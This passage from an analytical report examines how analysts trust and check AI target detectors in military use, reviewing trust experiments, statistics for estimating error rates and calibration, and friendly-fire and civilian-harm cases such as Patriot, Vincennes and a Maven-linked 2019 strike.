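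The journalist Shabibi (2026) examined the results of military operations in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after the military introduced Maven there, but changes in policy also contributed, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. The rise therefore can't show how often the detector was wrong, or whether its errors caused any of the deaths.

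### Experiments with military personnel

Most of the people in the experiments on easy errors were students or members of the public. Three recent experiments, with a total of 75 participants, tested how military personnel use or trust automated aids. None of these participants were recruited as imagery analysts, and none of the three experiments compared easy errors with hard ones.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to real working conditions, reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. The 36 active-duty participants had all trained to search sonar scans of the seabed for threats. Each scan contained five targets of the most important type and five of other types. A simulated aid circled suspected targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed some targets and circled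 some harmless objects, at rates modelled on those of systems in service. Smith and colleagues kept the rates secret for security reasons.

Participants stayed awake for about 24 hours. They completed one session without the aid while still rested, and three with it. When rested, they found 79.4% of the main targets with the aid and 78.7% without it, a difference of about one target in 180. They rejected about 20% of the circles that marked real targets and accepted about 25% of those that did not, so the group both underused and overused the aid.

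By the last session, participants' average trust had fallen from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, but they accepted and rejected circles at much the same rates as before. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to fatigue. Repeatedly seeing the aid make errors could also explain it, because participants saw more errors as they grew more tired.

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) tested 22 Army drone operators on a one-hour simulated mission. An aid alerted them to armoured personnel carriers, and they used the drone's camera to check each alert. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the other half. Its errors were false alarms.

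The two groups gave similar ratings on both trust questionnaires, but their answers to two individual questions differed. For example, operators with the more accurate aid were more inclined to believe the aid over themselves when unsure. Wilson and colleagues had planned to recruit 34 operators, but the pandemic prevented this. With 11 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust.

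*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) also found that trust ratings did not predict behaviour among 17 military aviators. The aviators did several simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. They were more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high, regardless of how much they said they trusted it. The sample was too small to rule out a weak link between trust and use, but the result fits Smith and colleagues' finding that operators can lose trust in an aid without using it less.

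Army researchers Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, also collected questionnaires and recordings from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six exercises ranging from a table-top war game to live firing. The equipment included armed drones and four-legged robots. The researchers had not yet reported how much the soldiers trusted the machines, but they found that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

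### How many images a test needs

Suppose a new detector makes one mistake in its first 20 photographs. Its observed error rate is 5%, but its true rate could be almost anything from excellent to very poor. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For one error in 20, its two ends are the values of *p* that solve these equations:

Lower end: 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.025

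Upper end: (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> + 20*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>19</sup> = 0.025

At the lower end of the range, a detector with an error rate of about 0.1% would have only a 2.5% chance of making one or more errors in 20. At the upper end, a detector with an error rate of about 25% would have only a 2.5% chance of making one error or none. The table shows how the range narrows in larger samples with the same observed error rate.

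| Errors observed | Range of plausible true error rates |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 5 in 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 15 in 300 | 2.8% to 8.1% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% |

A run without errors also leaves some doubt about a detector's true error rate. If a detector makes no errors in 300 photographs, its true error rate is probably below 1%, because a detector with a 1% error rate would do this only about 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of photographs.

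These calculations apply only if the photographs are a random sample and someone checks every answer. An analyst who starts counting because she saw a striking miss does not have a random sample, and one who counts only the errors she notices will leave out many of those on hard targets.

Misses are especially hard to measure when targets are rare. If 1 photograph in 100 contains a vehicle, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten vehicles. If the detector misses one of the ten, its true miss rate could be from 0.3% to 45%.

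A unit can use its checking time better by sampling the "present" and "absent" reports separately. Suppose the detector has examined 10,000 photographs and reported a vehicle in 400 of them. Analysts check 200 of these reports and find that 150 are correct, which suggests that the detector has found about 300 vehicles. They then search 600 of the 9,600 photographs reported "absent" and find three missed vehicles, which suggests about 48 misses among all 9,600. The detector has found an estimated 300 of 348 vehicles, or 86%.

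That estimate is still rough because it is based on only three misses in 600 photographs. The total number of misses could plausibly be between 10 and 140, so the detector's hit rate could be from about 68% to 97%. To narrow the range, the unit should focus most of its further checking on the "absent" reports.

The checkers also need a reliable way to find out where the targets are. If they look at the same photographs, they will overlook many of the vehicles that other analysts overlook, and the detector will appear to miss fewer hard targets than it does. Sharper images of the same place, another sensor or reports from the ground can reveal some of these vehicles. Alternatively, they can insert artificial targets into real images, as Smith and colleagues did with their sonar scans. They then know where every inserted target is, but artificial targets may be easier or harder to detect than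 real ones.

### Results by difficulty, terrain and sensor

A detector's overall score can change even when its accuracy on each kind of photograph stays the same. Suppose it is right on 97% of photographs of bare ground and 80% of photographs of snow. If snow appears in a tenth of the photographs in autumn, its overall score is 95.3%. If snow appears in half of them in January, the score drops to 88.5%. An analyst who sees only the overall score might conclude that the detector is failing everywhere, when she needs to be more careful only with snow.

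Separate scores for easy and hard images are useful for the same reason. The unit should use one group of unaided analysts to sort the images and a different group to compare people with the detector. If the same group does both, some images will count as hard only because those analysts happened to miss something, and people will appear worse on hard images than they are.

Testing every combination of conditions can take thousands of photographs. Two levels of difficulty, three kinds of terrain and two sensors make 12 groups, which would require 3,600 photographs at 300 each. If the unit calculates a 95% range for each group, there is also a 46% chance that at least one range will miss the true rate by chance. It makes sense to begin with the conditions that analysts meet most often and those in which an error would do most harm, then recheck any surprising result on new photographs.

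### Comparing the detector with unaided analysts

A detector that is right on 80% of woodland photographs may sound poor, but it could still be much better than the people who would otherwise do the work. For a fair comparison, the unit should give analysts the same photographs and the time they would have on duty. Suppose the results for 300 hard photographs are as follows:

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
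|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 170 | 70 |
| Detector wrong | 25 | 35 |

The detector is right on 240 photographs (80%) and the analyst on 195 (65%). Only the 95 photographs on which one is right and the other wrong help show which is better. The detector is right on 70 of these, so its true advantage is probably between 9 and 21 percentage points. The analyst is right on the other 25, so she could correct some of the detector's 60 errors if she knew when to overrule it. Several analysts should take the test, because one person's results don't reliably show how well others would do.

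The unit should also test analysts working with the detector, because an aid that performs well alone may not improve a team's results. Smith and colleagues found that trained operators detected no more targets with their aid than without it. If a detector outperforms analysts on hard images but doesn't help them find more targets, the problem is probably how they use its advice.

### Telling users how often the aid is wrong

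In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when users learn an aid's false-alarm rate. They asked 70 people from a Canadian university, with an average age of 20, to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half the images contained a mine. A simulated aid drew a box around any suspected mine and was right 83% of the time.

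Each participant used two versions of the aid, for 100 images each. One version raised false alarms on 6 of the 50 images without a mine and missed 11 of the 50 mines. The other raised 12 false alarms but missed only 5 mines. Each version therefore made 17 errors and had a *d′* of about 2. Half the participants were told each version's false-alarm rate before using it, and nobody learned whether their own answers were correct.

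The informed group trusted the aid more than the uninformed group did. Their decision criterion also stayed about the same with both versions of the aid, whereas uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms. But knowing the rate did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell mines from background.

The informed group's extra trust is more surprising because the script overstated how often the aid gave false alarms. Participants were told to expect them on 12% or 24% of trials, but these were percentages of the images without a mine. Over all trials, the rates were 6% and 12%. Participants may have trusted the aid more because they had been prepared for its errors, whatever the exact figure.

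Neither version of the aid helped people much. Across both groups, participants were right on 70% of images in their first unaided block, 84% in their second, and 81% or 82% with the aid. The second unaided block is the fairer comparison because people were still learning the task during the first. If someone with 84% unaided accuracy set the best criterion after each of the aid's reports, and their errors were independent of the aid's, they would be right about 90% of the time. Telling people the false-alarm rate did not bring them close to 90%.

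It might be more useful to tell users what share of the aid's "present" reports are correct, as Knocton and colleagues suggest. In their experiment, this share was 87% for the version with fewer false alarms and 79% for the other. If only 1 image in 100 contained a mine, the shares would drop to about 6% and 4%, even with the same hit and false-alarm rates. A unit therefore has to calculate the share from the images it receives, and update it when targets become more or less common.

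Analysts also need to know how often the detector's "absent" reports are wrong. In the earlier example with 10,000 photographs, only about 5 in every 1,000 that the detector reported empty contained a vehicle. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of missing a vehicle.

### Confidence scores

Many detectors give each detection a confidence score, which could help an analyst decide what to check. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 130 online participants corrected a model that labelled photographs of animals as cats or dogs. They saw each set of 15 photographs for 18 seconds. The model always mislabelled five photographs in a set and put yellow borders around them to show low confidence, while the correctly labelled photographs had green borders.

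For half the participants, the model's errors were all on cats and dogs, which it was supposed to recognise. For the others, the errors were all on animals it had not learned, such as squirrels. The type of error had little effect on people's willingness to rely on the model, which averaged 3.51 and 3.60 in the two groups on a seven-point scale. The second group said they understood the model slightly better. They also answered about half a second faster, but corrected an average of 4.25 of the five errors, compared with 4.57 in the first group.

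Harris and colleagues had no group without coloured borders, so their results do not show how much the confidence information helped. The confidence scores were also unrealistically good. Anyone who checked only the yellow borders would have found every error, yet some participants checked the green ones too because they did not trust the model. In real use, checking both would be sensible unless tests had shown that the model was almost never wrong when confident.

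A unit can test whether its detector's confidence scores are accurate by grouping the detector's reports by score. If the scores are meant as probabilities, about 180 of 200 reports scored near 0.9 should be correct. If only 140 are correct, analysts should treat a score of 0.9 as roughly a 70% chance that the report is correct. The unit should check easy and hard images separately, because scores may be accurate on average but too high in snow. An analyst also gets no score for a tank that the detector didn't mark, unless the software shows the weaker detections it normally hides.

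### Training that shows failures

Training can show analysts some of the detector's failures before they rely on it. In the spacecraft experiment, seeing the aid fail once cut the share of students who followed a later wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 5%. But people who learn to expect one kind of error can become worse at catching another, as Sanchez found with his deer warnings.

Showing analysts only a missed tank in an open field would therefore be poor training. They also need to see targets missed in woodland and convincing false alarms, and to know how often each kind of error occurs. Without those rates, a few memorable pictures could make a good detector seem unreliable. Knocton and colleagues showed all their participants an example of a miss and a false alarm, so their experiment can't show whether the examples helped. None of these studies tested whether training with both easy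 and hard failures stops people from overreacting to an easy one.

### What to do after an easy error

If a detector misses a tank on open ground in good light, the analyst should first record what might have caused the miss, including the camera, viewing angle, season and software version. Detectors often fail when conditions differ from those in their training images, so a recent change in any of these factors is a likely cause.

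She or a colleague can then test the detector on archived photographs of tanks in the same conditions. If it finds all of 59 randomly chosen tanks, its miss rate there is probably below 5%. If it misses 6 of the first 20, the true rate is probably between 12% and 54%, and she has good reason to stop relying on its "absent" reports in those conditions. The test should leave out the photograph that prompted it, because including a known miss would make the detector look worse than it is.

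While she waits for the results, the analyst can limit her distrust to similar photographs. If 50 of her 1,000 photographs show open ground from the suspect angle, she can search those herself in 50 minutes, at a minute each, while searching all 1,000 would take nearly 17 hours. She should keep following the detector on woodland if tests have shown that it does better than she does there, and she can still check whatever it marks on open ground.

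If the analyst can't find a shared condition, or there aren't enough archived photographs, the unit can mix photographs with known answers into the daily work. Twenty a day would give a sample of 300 in 15 days. The people in charge should decide beforehand what error rate would make them withdraw the detector, so that they don't withdraw it over one embarrassing miss.

A miss on an easy target is a reason to distrust the detector on hard ones too if it has also begun to miss known vehicles in woodland, or if previous tests have shown that its errors closely match what people find difficult. In either case, the analyst should check more of its work until the unit has tested it again.

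### Over-reliance when lives are at stake

Some military users may have good reason to be more suspicious of a detector than its error rate alone would justify, because analysts who trust it too much may help to kill people whom a second look would have saved. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how this happened with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003, which was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, Patriot misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved the engagement.

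Kahn and colleagues trace this partly to rote training drills and to Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, which had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. A few obvious failures might have made them more careful. On this view, the distrust that follows an error on an easy target is a useful safeguard, even when it makes people reject some good advice.

The unequal costs of the two possible mistakes strengthen the argument. Let *C* be the harm done by attacking the wrong target and *B* the harm done by failing to attack a real one. Attacking is justified on these terms only if the probability that the target is real exceeds

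*C* / (*C* + *B*)

If *C* is 50 times *B*, the probability must exceed 98%. A detector whose "present" reports are correct 95% of the time does not meet this standard, so an officer is right to refuse to attack on its report alone.

An analyst who won't attack on the basis of a detector's report alone can still use it to decide where to look for independent evidence. Defense One (2025) quotes Whitworth making a similar point about telling combatants from non-combatants: "you need to have layers." Suppose a second source confirms 90% of real targets and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. If it confirms a report that was 95% likely to be correct, that probability rises to 99.7%. This calculation assumes that the two sources make mistakes independently, but both might misread the same shadow.

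General distrust is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system, whose crews learned to put human judgement first. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, already fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one. The passengers would have survived if the crew had believed Aegis.

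Distrust caused by errors on easy targets may also protect people where they need protection least. A false detection in a cluttered street is more dangerous than an obvious mistake in an open field, because the analyst may not recognise it as false. Routine checks before any attack would cover both cases, whether or not the analyst had recently seen the detector fail.

Even a correct detection doesn't settle the most important question, which is who the target is. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack in which the friends were killed and the worker lost his right arm, according to Bureau of AI's summary of press reports. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not have learned who was inside from any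 test of how well it finds vehicles.
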